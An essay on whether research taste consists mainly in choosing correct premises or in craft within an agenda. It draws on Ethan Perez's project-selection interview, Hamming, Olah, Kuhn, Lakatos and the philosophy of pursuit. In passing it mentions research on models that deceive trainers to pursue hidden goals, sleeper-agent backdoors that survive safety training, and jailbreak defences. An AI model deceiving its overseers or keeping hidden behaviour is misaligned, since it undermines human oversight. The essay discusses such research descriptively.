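# Is research taste mainly a matter of choosing the right premises?

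## What the dispute over research taste is about

Research taste is the judgment researchers use to make open-ended decisions, such as which problem to work on and which experiment to run next. Supervisors try to teach it, and employers and funders look for signs of it, but they disagree about what it is. Some think it is mainly the ability to pick important problems. They argue that this requires a correct picture of the world, so nobody can judge how good a researcher is without judging whether the researcher's picture is true. Others think taste is a craft that a competent judge can recognise even in the work of someone whose assumptions the judge rejects.

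The disagreement is easy to see in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Many who work on it fear that a very capable system with the wrong aims could escape human control and do catastrophic harm. They disagree widely about where the danger lies and what would reduce it, and this affects how they judge one another's work.

### An exchange over project selection

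In *How I select alignment research projects*, an April 2024 interview on the discussion forum LessWrong, Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, described two ways of arriving at a project. Sometimes he works top-down, starting from a problem he wants to solve and looking for an approach. At other times he works bottom-up, starting from a technique or result that looks promising and working out what it is good for along the way. He thought alignment researchers underrated working bottom-up.

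His example was situational awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use. Perez knew that other people cared about the topic, and when he tried some questions on a few models, the answers were interesting enough to give him a place to start. He had not ranked it as the most pressing topic in the field. He said many areas of alignment were "empirically bottlenecked", meaning that people had discussed them for a long time but nobody had turned the ideas into experiments. After a day or so of trials, he would write up the results with a motivation, send the document round, and use the reaction to help decide whether to continue.

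He did not recommend this in every situation. It works best when plenty of easy work remains, as it did around the release of GPT-3 and does again whenever models gain a new capability. It helps less when researchers don't yet know what would be worth demonstrating. Before one project, his collaborator Evan Hubinger spent a week just thinking about which kind of failure to build into a model on purpose. That week partly led to the "sleeper agents" paper, which found that standard safety training can fail to remove hidden behaviour from a model.

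A commenter on the forum wrote that Perez was not a good example of how to choose projects. The commenter described the method as starting from whatever seems quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about, and called it "a recipe for very mediocre projects". In the commenter's view, such projects would reliably produce publications and get discussed, but someone else would probably have done something similar anyway, and the work wouldn't change how anyone thinks or builds.

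Perez answered that readers who dislike his research should ignore his advice on choosing projects. The advice depends on his belief that too few people are working on some reasonably promising lines of alignment research, and that someone who executes quickly and well could, say, double the amount of good work on one of them. For anyone who thinks the existing lines are unpromising, or already have more people than they deserve, his is "the wrong approach". He guessed that part of the disagreement was over whether alignment is short of ideas or short of execution.

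If that guess is right, much of the dispute over Perez's taste is about the state of the field. The commenter did not accuse him of running experiments badly. If the existing lines of work lead nowhere, more effort on them is wasted however fast it goes, and a researcher who takes direction from colleagues' conversation will keep wasting it. But if several of them are sound and understaffed, the same habits look like good judgment, because the field is short of people who can turn a much-discussed worry into an experiment by the end of the week. Even the charge that someone else would have done the work depends on a belief about how many capable people are available to do it.

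Some of the criticism holds either way, though. Perez described himself as less opinionated than others about which areas matter, and credited his colleagues with drawing him towards interesting problems. A researcher who borrows beliefs this way depends on those colleagues being right and gets little warning when they are wrong. One could call that a defect of taste or a sensible division of labour.

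### Premises, worldviews and agendas

Here, a *premise* is a belief about the world, or about what matters, that must hold for a piece of research to be worth doing. A researcher's *worldview* is the whole set of premises they use to decide what is important. An *agenda* is a line of research together with the premises that justify it, so two groups can run similar experiments and still have different agendas.

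At the time of the interview, for example, Perez was working on adversarial robustness, which aims to build models that resist users' attempts to trick them into harmful behaviour (jailbreaking). Perez justified the work by arguing that models would soon be capable enough for a successful jailbreak to do serious damage. That is an empirical premise, a claim about the present or future world that events can confirm or refute. Other empirical premises are broader. The alignment researcher Leo Gao proposed a historical investigation of how incremental improvements relate to paradigm shifts, arguing that the answer heavily influences which directions people choose. Someone who thinks breakthroughs grow out of many small improvements has more reason to work on today's methods than someone who thinks they come from elsewhere.

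Value premises concern what is worth caring about. Two people might agree on every forecast about AI and still rank projects differently because one gives great weight to future generations and the other gives most weight to people who are suffering now. No experiment will settle that disagreement. *Project(ion) Management*, a paper in the philosophy of science, discusses philosopher Wendy Parker's approach to giving values a limited place in research. Participants begin with a planning stage, "Problem Selection", in which they specify their research questions. They also commit in advance to the standards by which they will later justify their choices, much as pre-registration commits a researcher to an analysis plan. Values may influence those choices but may not justify them. If researchers can maintain that separation, readers who do not share their values can still judge the work by the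 standards they announced.

Other premises concern tractability, or which problems people can solve now. Richard Hamming, the mathematician whose advice to work on important problems underlies much of the argument for premises, called a workable way of starting on a problem an *attack*. Perez has rules of thumb for spotting when a project lacks a good attack. He grows wary when an experiment takes more than a day to return a result, and warier when a project needs a month of preparation before its first experiment. He allows exceptions. The method of training models on human feedback may have taken its inventors many person-months up front, and he thinks an idea that good can be worth the time.

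The line between premises and craft is hardest to draw for beliefs about tractability, which go out of date quickly. Perez once wanted a set of tests for undesirable tendencies in models, such as a stated wish for power. He wrote some examples by hand and sent them to a contractor whose workers wrote more, but each round took about a week and the workers found the task harder than he had expected. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get language models to write the tests, and by the end of the weekend he had a working set. The project went on to produce hundreds. He was right about a premise, that the models of the day could already do this job, but he came to it by working on the problem and growing impatient with the pace, which is how people usually describe a craft.

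In many sciences, a false empirical premise soon shows up because experiments built on it fail. In alignment, the most important premises often concern systems that do not exist yet. Perez and co-authors at Anthropic wrote in 2023 that there was almost no strong empirical evidence for the failures that worried them most, in which a model deceives its trainers so that it can pursue other goals later. They explained this partly by noting that such a failure requires several abilities at once, including situational awareness and deceptive reasoning. Their remedy was to produce small versions of the failures deliberately and study those.

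Evidence about deceptive behaviour, including the early sleeper agents result, has grown since then. Experiments that plant hidden behaviour in a model can show that training fails to remove it, but not how often it would arise without being planted. Findings about today's models also bear on the disputed premises only if they extrapolate to more capable models. The most direct test, which nobody proposes to run, would be to give a powerful system the means to take over and watch what it does.

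Because the premises are so hard to check, people who evaluate alignment research often fall back on *conditional assessment*, which means judging how good a piece of work would be if its agenda's premises were true. A reviewer who doubts that jailbreaks matter much can assume for the sake of argument that they do, and then ask whether a robustness project has compared the plausible defences fairly (Perez lists training the model to resist jailbreaks, monitoring it while it runs, and using its internal workings). This standard is broader than *soundness*, which is how well the work's methods and evidence support its claims. A sound experiment can still miss the part of the problem that would matter most if the agenda were right, and a reviewer making a conditional assessment should notice that.

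A reader can instead take the execution for granted and judge the project's *importance*, which is how much the answer to its research question would matter if someone found it. Perez circulates a two-page plan before committing to a project, and the most useful comment he gets at that stage is often that the project would not be very important even if it succeeded completely. He mentions Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as especially good at giving this kind of feedback.

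### The premise view and the craft view

On the *premise view*, taste consists mainly in choosing important problems under correct premises. The forum post *The Field of AI Alignment* gives a severe version of this idea, claiming that most people in AI safety are looking for their keys under the streetlight, working on easy problems instead of plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. The post largely takes this as given and acknowledges that many readers will disagree, so it illustrates the premise view more than it argues for it. If the diagnosis is right, however skillfully researchers solve the easy problems, their solutions may do nothing for survival, and a field full of able people can make little progress toward its purpose. Such a field lacks judgment about what matters, which is what the premise view says "taste" should mainly mean.

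The *craft view* is that taste is a skill which a judge can assess within the assumptions of any agenda. Its defenders point to the many decisions that remain after a researcher has chosen an agenda, and they can appeal to a broad definition of taste, such as that of the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, which covers small decisions as well as large ones. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* (2023), a working list drawn from a conversation with Dane Sherburn about his time in a training programme for alignment researchers, includes questions about both premises and craft. It begins with a question about premises, which is whether researchers can tell themselves a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of catastrophe from AI. Later questions are whether they can explain the research question in a few sentences, and whether any result would change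 their mind or they already know what they are likely to find. A reader who thinks the story about catastrophe is far-fetched can still answer these later questions and notice when a researcher has answered them badly.

Each side can accept what the other finds obvious. Defenders of the craft view can agree that work on a false premise may turn out to be worthless, and object only to blaming the researcher's taste. Clumsy work on the right problem often fails, and defenders of the premise view can agree with that too.

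Each view has a problem. Assessing a researcher's taste with the agenda taken as given leaves out part of that taste, because choosing an agenda is itself an open-ended decision, and about the largest a researcher makes. The premise view has trouble accounting for luck. A student may hold true premises only because a supervisor held them, and it seems odd to credit that student with better taste than an equally careful student who inherited false ones.

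### Three readings of "main component"

When people say that choosing the right premises is the main component of taste, they can mean at least three things.

The dispute may be about what the word "taste" means. LessWrong's topic page *Research Taste* defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. If "productive" means producing things that matter, then having the right premises is already part of the definition. A narrower definition, the ability to judge whether a question is worth pursuing, favours premises even more strongly. The broader definition at the head of this section favours craft, since it also includes choosing the next experiment. On this *definitional reading*, no data could settle the dispute, because the answer depends on which definition a person chooses.

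On the *explanatory reading*, the main component of research taste is whatever accounts for most of the difference between researchers' results. What that is depends on which researchers one compares. Members of a team with a shared agenda hold most of the same premises, so premises can explain little of why one of them gets further than another. Across a whole field, rival camps hold incompatible premises and at least one camp must be wrong, so premises could explain a great deal. The answer also depends on what one counts as a result. Perez's critic expected his method to do well at producing publications but badly at changing what anyone does.

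The *assessor's reading* concerns what someone who hires or funds researchers should weigh most. A quality that matters enormously to results can still be a poor criterion if the assessor cannot tell who has it. A commenter under *The Field of AI Alignment* argued that if good work stays illegible for years, funders will find it hard to decide whom to pay for it and to persuade others to pay. Such a funder can back people who share the funder's own premises, which is a bet that those premises are right. Or the funder can reward qualities that show early, such as clear questions and quick experiments, and may then end up paying for more work on problems chosen because they are easy. Perez compromises by asking his readers about both importance and ease, but he picks readers whose opinions on AI safety he already respects, so their verdicts on importance are not wholly independent of his.

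The premise view may be right on one of these readings and the craft view on another. Premises could account for most of the difference in what researchers achieve, but an assessor who can't reliably tell true premises from false ones might still do better to judge craft. Conversely, if nearly everyone in a field shares the same premises, craft might explain most of the differences in what they achieve, but a funder deciding whether to support the field at all would still have to look hardest at those premises.

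## The argument that taste is choosing the right premises

Scientists have long told beginners to work on important problems. The immunologist Peter Medawar wrote in 1979 that anyone who wants to make important discoveries must study important problems (quoted in Today in Science History's *Sir Peter B. Medawar Quotes on Discovery*). He said the answer had to matter to science or to mankind, and that it was not enough for a problem to be interesting. In *How to choose a good scientific problem*, the biologist Uri Alon (2009) called choosing good problems essential to being a good scientist and complained that scientists rarely discuss how to do it. He warned that people who have to work it out alone may just choose whatever will get them into a valued journal and then into a permanent job.

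Richard Hamming gave the best-known version of the advice. It supports the premise view, but less simply than people who quote it tend to suggest.

### Hamming's question at lunch

Hamming (1915–1998) was an American mathematician. In 1945 he joined the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, where he ran the computing machines so that the physicists could return to physics. He saw Feynman, Fermi and Oppenheimer at close range, envied them, and wanted to know what made them different from him. From 1946 to 1976 he worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where he shared an office for a while with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and invented the error-correcting codes named after him. While there, he read biographies and asked colleagues how they had come to do what they did. He presented his conclusions in *You And Your Research* (Hamming, 1986), a talk to about 200 people at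 Bell Communications Research in New Jersey on 7 March 1986, which set out to explain why so few scientists make significant contributions.

At Bell Labs, Hamming started eating lunch with the chemists. He asked them what the important problems in chemistry were, and a week or so later he asked which of those they were working on. Later he asked why, if their work was not important and would not lead to anything important, they were at Bell Labs doing it. The chemists stopped welcoming him. That autumn one of them, Dave McCall, told him that he had thought about the remark all summer and found it worthwhile, though he had not changed his research. McCall soon became head of his department and later a member of the National Academy of Engineering, while Hamming said he never heard of any of the others again.

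He concluded that people who do not work on important problems are unlikely to do important work, which he called "perfectly obvious". He added that the average scientist spends almost all their time on problems they believe are unimportant and will lead to nothing important.

The story is weak evidence. It concerns one table and one success, and McCall succeeded without changing what he worked on. Hamming also chose to study successful people. In *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* (1997), he argued that this is more efficient because there are so many ways of being wrong. But someone who looks only at successes will not learn how many people chose important problems and made no progress.

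Hamming's question also sets a lower standard than the premise view. He asked the chemists what mattered in chemistry, then compared their answer with how they spent their days. He had caught himself in the same fault, believing one thing and spending the whole week working toward another. A chemist who was thoroughly mistaken about chemistry could pass this test, as long as he acted on his beliefs.

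Elsewhere in the talk, Hamming did care whether his picture was true. For years he kept Friday afternoons, about a tenth of his working time, for large questions such as how computers would change science. When nine in ten experiments were done in the laboratory and one on a computer, he told the company's vice presidents that the proportions would reverse. They thought he had no sense of reality. By his account, he was right, and they built laboratories they did not need. In this case he could tell where to work because he had a correct belief about the future, and skill in planning laboratories would not have made up for lacking it.

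### Problems without an attack

LessWrong's reference page *The Hamming Question* opens with the usual short version, in which Hamming asks scientists what the most important problems in their field are and why they aren't working on them. This version omits a condition from Hamming's talk, quoted further down the page, that a problem is important only if someone has a way to attack it. Nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity, although each would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize and any sum of money. Hamming said they were not important problems because nobody had a way to attack them.

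In the talk, Hamming said that a reasonable attack, not the consequence, makes a problem important. Taken literally, that can't be right, since many trivial problems have reasonable attacks. The written version of *You and Your Research*, which became the last chapter of his book, is more careful and treats importance as depending on both a reasonable attack and how much the answer would matter.

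An important problem in Hamming's sense therefore needs an answer that would matter and a workable way to start. Whether there is a way to start is partly a premise, a belief about what nature and the available tools allow, but it also depends on the researcher. Shannon wanted to code messages so that they would survive a noisy channel, but he did not know how to construct a good code. So he imagined choosing a code at random and asked how well the average random code would do. He proved that the average could be made as good as anyone liked, and since at least one code must be no worse than the average, good codes had to exist. Plenty of engineers could have agreed that reliable communication mattered, but Shannon found a way to start, and Hamming attributed that to courage.

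Sometimes Hamming made a problem important by the way he handled it. He once had to use an early digital computer to solve a set of differential equations for the military that the best analog machines had failed to solve. His method was ugly but it worked. Then he realised that every analog laboratory would search his report for flaws, and that the real task was to show that a digital machine could beat analog ones on their own ground. He devised an elegant method and switched the program to it. The answers were the same, but other people used the method for years. He had not chosen the assignment, but he thought that changing it slightly had turned trivial work into important work.

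Hamming also thought people could care too much about importance. He said that after winning a Nobel Prize, the physicist Walter Brattain could work only on great problems, and that Shannon had the same trouble after information theory. They stopped working on the small problems that grow into great ones. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn went further and denied that importance is what makes a scientific problem good. Hamming advised keeping ten or twenty important problems in mind and dropping everything else when a new idea offered a promising approach to one of them. Following this advice takes both a correct view of what matters and the ability to recognise a promising approach.

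Some people who take up Hamming's question deliberately drop his condition that an important problem must have a reasonable attack. A commenter under *The Hamming Question* argued that there were no reasonable attacks on the alignment problem, but that the possible consequences were so great that people had to try anyway. This position is natural for someone who holds the premise view. If the stakes are as high as the commenter believed, looking for an attack may be the most valuable work available, even though Hamming would not yet have called the problem important.

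One passage in Hamming's book fits the premise view badly. A drunken sailor who takes *n* random steps ends up about √*n* steps from his starting point on average, but if something in one direction attracts him, he covers a distance proportional to *n*. Hamming used this to argue that a career needs a vision. He expected students to object that their vision would probably be wrong, and replied that accuracy matters less than they might think, because getting anywhere is better than drifting.

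Hamming's calculation can easily be extended to visions that are somewhat wrong. Over 10,000 steps, the drifting sailor ends up about 100 steps away. A sailor who walks straight but 60 degrees off course still makes 5,000 steps of progress in the right direction. Once he is more than 90 degrees off, every step takes him the wrong way, and he would have done better to drift. So Hamming's tolerance is reasonable only if the premises are roughly right. He could be relaxed because he was talking about personal greatness, and he said that the path his students took to it was none of his business, but someone who funds research to prevent a particular disaster has to care about the path.

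### Taste as choosing problems, and as believing the right things

Hamming spoke of "style" and of important problems. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, used the word "taste" in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) and defined it as roughly the ability to choose good problems. He thought taste was hard to develop because it often takes months to find out whether an idea was any good, so a researcher may get feedback only a few times a year. His exercises are ways of getting more feedback, though it is less reliable.

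In Olah's first exercise, a researcher writes down a list of ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the disagreements. In the second, researchers watch what happens when other people try ideas they have also had. Olah also suggests interviewing researchers about how they pick problems, and reading the history of science to see why some people pursued important directions that their contemporaries ignored. The last exercise is to question the taste of one's own community by asking where it has been wrong in the past few years and what the strongest version of a rival school's view is.

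These exercises don't all train the same thing. A mentor's rating measures how far the student agrees with the mentor, while how an idea turns out when someone else pursues it is evidence about the idea itself. In a comment Olah included, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy said that most of his mistakes in research came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected, and that most of his best work had at first struck people as useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since people whose mentors were right to discourage them are seldom asked for advice.

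Olah's definition sounds like the premise view, but some of his advice does not. He says that nobody can have taste in a vacuum and recommends helping with other people's projects before trying to pick the perfect problem. He also says that students whose interests differ from their adviser's can move elsewhere, or temporarily adopt the group's interests and "try to exercise good taste within those interests". The second option would make no sense if taste were only a matter of choosing the right agenda. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, similarly said in IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026) that asking the right question takes taste, which separates great scientists from good ones, and that people can only really develop it by doing research.

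Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the papers on the image-recognition network AlexNet and the language model GPT-3, came closer to identifying taste with correct belief. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked him in November 2025 what research taste was, Sutskever, speaking only for himself, said he was guided by a sense of how AI should be, which he got by thinking about how people are, "but thinking correctly". Someone who wants to imitate the brain must decide which of its features matter. Sutskever said the folds probably don't and the neurons do, because there are so many of them. He also said a neural network should learn from experience because the brain does. He looks for beauty, simplicity and correct inspiration from the brain, all at once, and the more of each he finds, the more he trusts what he calls a top-down belief.

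That belief matters when experiments go badly. A failed experiment may mean that the direction is wrong or that the code has a bug, and the result alone often doesn't show which. Someone who is confident that something like this has to work will keep debugging. This supports the premise view because, on Sutskever's account, a belief about how intelligence works helps to settle even a small decision that looks like pure craft, such as whether to spend another week looking for a bug.

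But the same confidence would keep a researcher debugging an idea that can't work, and it would feel no different. Beauty is an uncertain guide to which ideas will work. In *Two rules for good research taste*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso describes spending years on Bayesian machine learning, in which a model assigns probabilities to its possible settings instead of using just one. Methods with strong theoretical justification and difficult mathematics fascinated him. He learned nearly every technique in the field and drafted a paper on a new one that was faster and more precise than the usual approach to a narrow task. He then concluded that he understood why the whole programme would never work. His first rule is now to distrust a direction that has a lot of mathematics and promise but no impressive results. He thinks taste is objective and would ideally identify exactly which problems people can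 solve and which approaches will succeed. By that standard, his skill in those years was not good taste.

### The argument in steps

The case for the premise view is strongest when it claims more than that premises matter a great deal. It then says that nobody can coherently assess taste while leaving them out:

1. People value research for its results, such as an explanation, a cure or a disaster that does not happen.
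2. Whether the results have that value depends on whether the premises behind the research hold.
3. Judging what is worth doing therefore requires some belief about those premises.
4. Taste is judgment about what is worth doing, so a verdict on taste that ignores the premises is empty.

The claim of incoherence rests on step 4. The first three steps show only that an assessor who ignores the premises leaves out something large, and a defender of the craft view could accept that. Step 1 is a little too strong, because some people value understanding for its own sake, and their work depends on fewer premises. But it still depends on some. Garriga-Alonso also wanted to understand things, and he felt cheated when he reached his goal.

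On a modest reading of step 4, a conditional assessment is meaningful but incomplete, and the argument succeeds. Suppose an assessor says, "If jailbreaks will soon do serious harm, this is a well-chosen project." That sentence has content and could be false. But the assessor can't drop the "if" and call the project well chosen without also believing that jailbreaks will do serious harm.

On the ambitious reading, even a verdict that takes the researcher's premises as given is empty. The best support for this reading comes from asking how many premises the assessor should grant. A research agenda rests on broad premises, such as the belief that jailbreaks will matter, and narrow ones, such as the belief that a certain experiment will show which defence works best. If the assessor grants all of them, including the researcher's belief that this experiment is the most useful one to run next,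 they must approve of every choice. If they grant only some, they have to decide which to leave open, and will judge those by their own beliefs. Either way, nobody assesses taste without relying on premises.

That is a difficulty for anyone who thinks craft can be judged neutrally, but a verdict on craft can still have content. A reader who assumed for the sake of argument that Bayesian methods would pay off could still have advised Garriga-Alonso on which of two projects would teach him more, and that advice could have been right or wrong. The ambitious conclusion follows only if narrow judgments like this one hardly count as taste, and steps 1 to 3 do not establish that.

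### When a true premise is luck

The premise view makes taste depend partly on luck, which is a problem for it. The biochemist Max Perutz won a Nobel Prize for his work on the structure of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. In *True Science*, in the London Review of Books, he recalled that a cousin's husband, also a biochemist, had told him haemoglobin was important, and he counted himself lucky. Another student given an equally confident tip about a protein that led nowhere would have shown the same judgment, but would have had worse taste if taste means having true premises.

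A defender of the premise view can reply that taste requires *well-supported* premises, which a researcher has good reason to believe given the evidence at the time. By that standard the two students are equal, as they should be. The standard also separates false premises that were reasonable to believe from those that weren't, which an assessor can't do by checking only whether a premise was true. Garriga-Alonso gives two reasons for having gone into Bayesian machine learning. One was that mathematics so few people could follow must lead to truths that few could reach. The other was that, when he began his doctorate, the only successful algorithm of a certain kind owed its success to estimating its own uncertainty. The first is a poor reason and the second a fairly good one, although the algorithm's success turned out to be more or less a one-off.

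The reply weakens the argument, because step 2 makes the value of research depend on whether its premises are *true*, while taste now depends on whether they are well supported. A researcher with excellent taste may therefore produce nothing of value, as defenders of the craft view have always said. Weighing evidence for a premise also looks a good deal like a craft. Hamming said that great scientists believe a theory enough to go ahead and doubt it enough to notice its faults, and that Darwin wrote down every piece of evidence against his beliefs because he would otherwise forget it. An assessor can look for such habits long before anyone knows whether the theory is true.

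The two standards are connected because good reasons should lead to true premises more often than bad ones do. Hamming argued something similar, citing Einstein and Shannon as evidence that the same people produce great results too often for success to be a matter of luck. But some repetition would happen by luck alone. If 10,000 researchers each made three bets with a one-in-ten chance of success, about ten of them would win all three. Success also brings resources and confidence that help with the next attempt, as Hamming observed in colleagues. Repeated success is some evidence of good judgment, but it does not show whether the judgment lay in choosing premises or in working from them.

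There is also usually little record to judge from. If a researcher finds out whether individual ideas were good only a few times a year, as Olah says, they find out about their broadest premises far less often. It took Garriga-Alonso years to find out about one.

### Whose premises count as correct

An assessor who demands correct premises will end up demanding their own. Nobody has a list of true premises to check against, and the person judging can't separate "this is false" from "I don't believe this." If the vice presidents at Bell Labs had graded Hamming's taste by his picture of the future, they would have failed him. At Bell Labs around the same time, Bill Pfann's department thought little of him and his idea of purifying materials by zone melting. Hamming asked around, heard this, and helped him anyway. The process proved essential for making transistors, and Pfann later won the prizes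 in his field.

Defenders of the premise view can answer that every judgment has this weakness. A mathematician who checks a proof relies on their own grasp of mathematics, but nobody concludes that correctness is a matter of opinion. Assessors also misjudge ability. Hamming admitted that he would have fired a colleague named Clogston, who later invented a new kind of cable and then had a steady stream of good ideas.

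The answer is fair, but it works better for proofs than for premises. Mathematicians who disagree about a proof can usually go through it line by line until one of them concedes, but assessors have no such procedure for deciding what will matter in twenty years. In an essay in the *FGLS reading package*, the physicist Steven Weinberg reminded students that professors assign problems they know to be solvable. Outside the classroom, he wrote, it is very hard to know which problems are important, and nobody ever knows whether a problem is solvable at a given moment in history.

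So it matters whether an assessor rewards premises because they are true, because they are well supported, or because the assessor shares them. Hamming's forecast about computers was true, and he had grounds for it, because at Los Alamos he had seen calculation replace an experiment that nobody could do on a small scale. His vice presidents did not share it. In Bayesian machine learning, by Garriga-Alonso's account, the premise was false, but the professors and experienced researchers around him acted as if it were true, and he later wondered how they could not have known.

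The assessor can immediately check only one of the three, which is whether a premise is shared. To find out whether it is well supported, they have to ask for the researcher's reasons and take them seriously even when the conclusion seems wrong, much as Olah asks people to do with rival schools. An assessor who skips that work will still feel they are rewarding good judgment. If most assessors in a field skip it, newcomers who hold the popular premise will get the jobs and later assess others, and the premise will grow more popular without anyone finding new evidence for it.

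## The argument that taste is craft within an agenda

Assessors who don't want to reward researchers merely for agreeing with them could judge only how well each researcher works within his or her own premises. The craft view depends on this being possible. Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos both gave reasons to think it is, although neither was writing about taste. They also disagreed with each other, and Lakatos complained that Kuhn had made scientific change look like religious conversion.

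### Good puzzles need not matter

Kuhn's remark that importance does not make a problem good comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where he described the ordinary research scientists do between revolutions. They work within a *paradigm*, a set of achievements and commitments that their whole field takes for granted. The paradigm gives them laws, trusted instruments and a sense of what counts as a solution. Kuhn compared their research problems to crosswords and jigsaws, which test skill.

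Kuhn argued that a puzzle must have a solution and rules for reaching it, but that the solution need not be important. He imagined a jigsaw whose pieces came at random from two different boxes. Even the cleverest person would probably fail to finish it, so it could not show how clever they were. He thought that curing cancer and securing a lasting peace were often not puzzles, because they may have no solution. He also thought importance could not explain why scientists devote years to a problem. Computing tables of planetary positions often yields information as significant as a better spectrometer would, but scientists avoid it because it repeats what others have done.

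If a problem has a solution and everyone accepts the rules, failure reflects on the scientist, not on nature. An assessor can then measure skill without asking whether the paradigm is true. But the scientist must keep to the rules. When eighteenth-century astronomers could not derive the moon's motion from Newton's laws, some proposed changing the law of gravity, which Kuhn regarded as making up a new puzzle instead of solving the old one.

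Kuhn saw a drawback to this arrangement. A paradigm can cut a field off from socially important problems that its members cannot state in its terms, which is close to the complaint that alignment researchers study what is easy to study rather than what matters. His measure of skill also works only while scientists take the paradigm for granted, because only then can they assume that their problems have solutions. Neel Nanda, in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), calls his own field pre-paradigmatic. He works on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. When a project in that field fails, the researcher may have lacked skill, or the problem may have had no solution.

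### Bohr's atom

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes Lakatos's methodology as a radical revision of Karl Popper's way of telling science from non-science. Popper had asked scientists to name in advance the observation that would make them give up a theory. Lakatos thought good scientists rarely work like that. They keep a theory despite contrary facts, and they are often right to do so.

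Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, judged whole research programmes, which are roughly what the craft view calls agendas. Each has a *hard core* of assumptions that its members have decided not to give up. For Newtonians these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. A *protective belt* of auxiliary assumptions, which members are willing to change, surrounds the core. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and asks whether the atmosphere has bent the planet's light or an unknown planet is pulling it off course. A programme is *progressive* if such changes lead to predictions of new facts and at least some of the predictions come true. It is *degenerating* if its members only adjust the belt to fit facts they already know.

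Lakatos thought a programme could have merit whether or not its core was true, and that a theory could have supreme scientific value even if nobody believed it. His example was Niels Bohr's early model of the atom. Ernest Rutherford had pictured the atom as a tiny planetary system in which electrons orbit a nucleus. There was good evidence for this picture, but also for the accepted theory of electromagnetism, which implied that such an atom should collapse. In 1913 Bohr built his model without resolving the contradiction. He proposed that an electron can occupy only certain orbits and gives off light only when it jumps between them. If it loses energy *E* in a jump, the light has frequency *ν*, where *E* = *hν* and *h* is Planck's constant. He assumed that ordinary mechanics holds for the orbits but not for the jumps.

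On these assumptions, an electron that drops from orbit *n* to orbit *m* around a nucleus of charge *Z* (1 for hydrogen) gives off light with a frequency proportional to *Z*²(1/*m*² − 1/*n*²). Physicists already knew the series of lines for *m* = 2 and *m* = 3. The formula also predicted others, and they found those for *m* = 1 in 1914, *m* = 4 in 1922 and *m* = 5 in 1924.

One known series of lines did not fit Bohr's model of hydrogen. Edward Pickering had seen it in the light of a star, and Alfred Fowler had produced it in a tube containing hydrogen and helium. They attributed it to hydrogen because it converged on the same limit as one of hydrogen's series. Bohr replied that the lines came from helium that had lost an electron. For helium *Z* is 2, so its series for *m* = 4 has the same limit as hydrogen's for *m* = 2, because 2²/4² equals 1/2². He correctly predicted that the lines would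 appear in a tube of helium and chlorine with no hydrogen in it.

Fowler then objected that the measured wavelengths did not quite fit Bohr's model, which made the helium frequencies exactly four times those of the corresponding hydrogen lines. Bohr answered that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, when it and the electron both circle their common centre of gravity. Replacing the electron's mass *m*ₑ with *m*ₑ/(1 + *m*ₑ/*M*), where *M* is the mass of the nucleus, raised the ratio from 4 to about 4.0016, and Fowler conceded the point.

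Lakatos admitted that his sketch simplified the history and that readers should treat parts of it very skeptically. Still, the episode is good evidence for the craft view. Bohr's assumptions contradicted each other, and physicists later abandoned his orbits altogether. Yet his colleagues could see that he was working brilliantly without waiting to learn whether the foundations were sound.

Bohr's case is weaker evidence that truth doesn't matter. His programme made successful predictions partly because some of its core was right. Atoms do have discrete energy levels, and *E* = *hν* is still in the textbooks. Lakatos's standard is also not a conditional assessment, since applying it means checking predictions against nature. Nor did Lakatos excuse the contradiction in Bohr's programme. He wrote that a science that aims at truth must aim at consistency, and that researchers may isolate an inconsistency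 for a while but must keep treating it as a problem. He criticised Bohr for later coming to think that physics could accept inconsistencies permanently.

### Working on an idea without believing it

Lakatos's standard is of little use for judging a proposal, because it needs results. Later philosophers have asked what could justify work on an idea before there are any. *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) traces their discussion to Larry Laudan, who in 1977 distinguished *accepting* a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from *pursuing* it, which means working on it and is possible even while believing a rival. Laudan thought scientists often pursue theories that are plainly less worthy of belief than the competition, and that one person can alternate between two traditions that contradict each other. If nobody pursued less credible theories, no new theory would get started,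 since a new theory nearly always has less evidence behind it than the one it would replace.

Laudan proposed accepting the tradition that has solved the most important problems and pursuing the one that is solving new problems fastest. Suppose one tradition has solved 300 problems in a century and another has solved 12 in two years. Laudan would accept the first and pursue the second, which is solving problems twice as fast. Fischer points out that a new idea has no rate of progress, so the rule cannot explain why anyone worked on it first. He adds that a past rate may not continue. Counting solved problems also requires agreement on which problems matter. People who disagree about an agenda usually disagree about that too, so applying the rule still requires judging premises.

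Pursuing an idea is different from accepting it by a lower standard, because scientists who followed that standard would always pursue the best-established theories, as *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) argues. Some reasons for working on an idea have nothing to do with whether it is true. Fischer discusses Will Fleisher's examples, which include an analogy that suggests new experiments and a theory that is easy to test. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) mentions toy models such as Thomas Schelling's model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, which researchers think is worth exploring even though they know it grossly distorts real cities.

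Duerr and Fischer want scientifically competent evaluators to weigh what an idea may yield against what pursuing it will require. A project can be worth doing even when its hypothesis is probably false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, confirming it would be worth 100 units, refuting it would be worth 20, and the test takes resources worth 15 units. The expected gain is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28, so the test is worth running. If refuting the hypothesis would teach nobody anything, the expected gain drops to 10 and the test is no longer worth running. A skilled researcher therefore looks for designs in which either result is informative. Physicists argued for the Large Hadron Collider partly on the ground that they would learn a great deal whether or not they found the Higgs boson.

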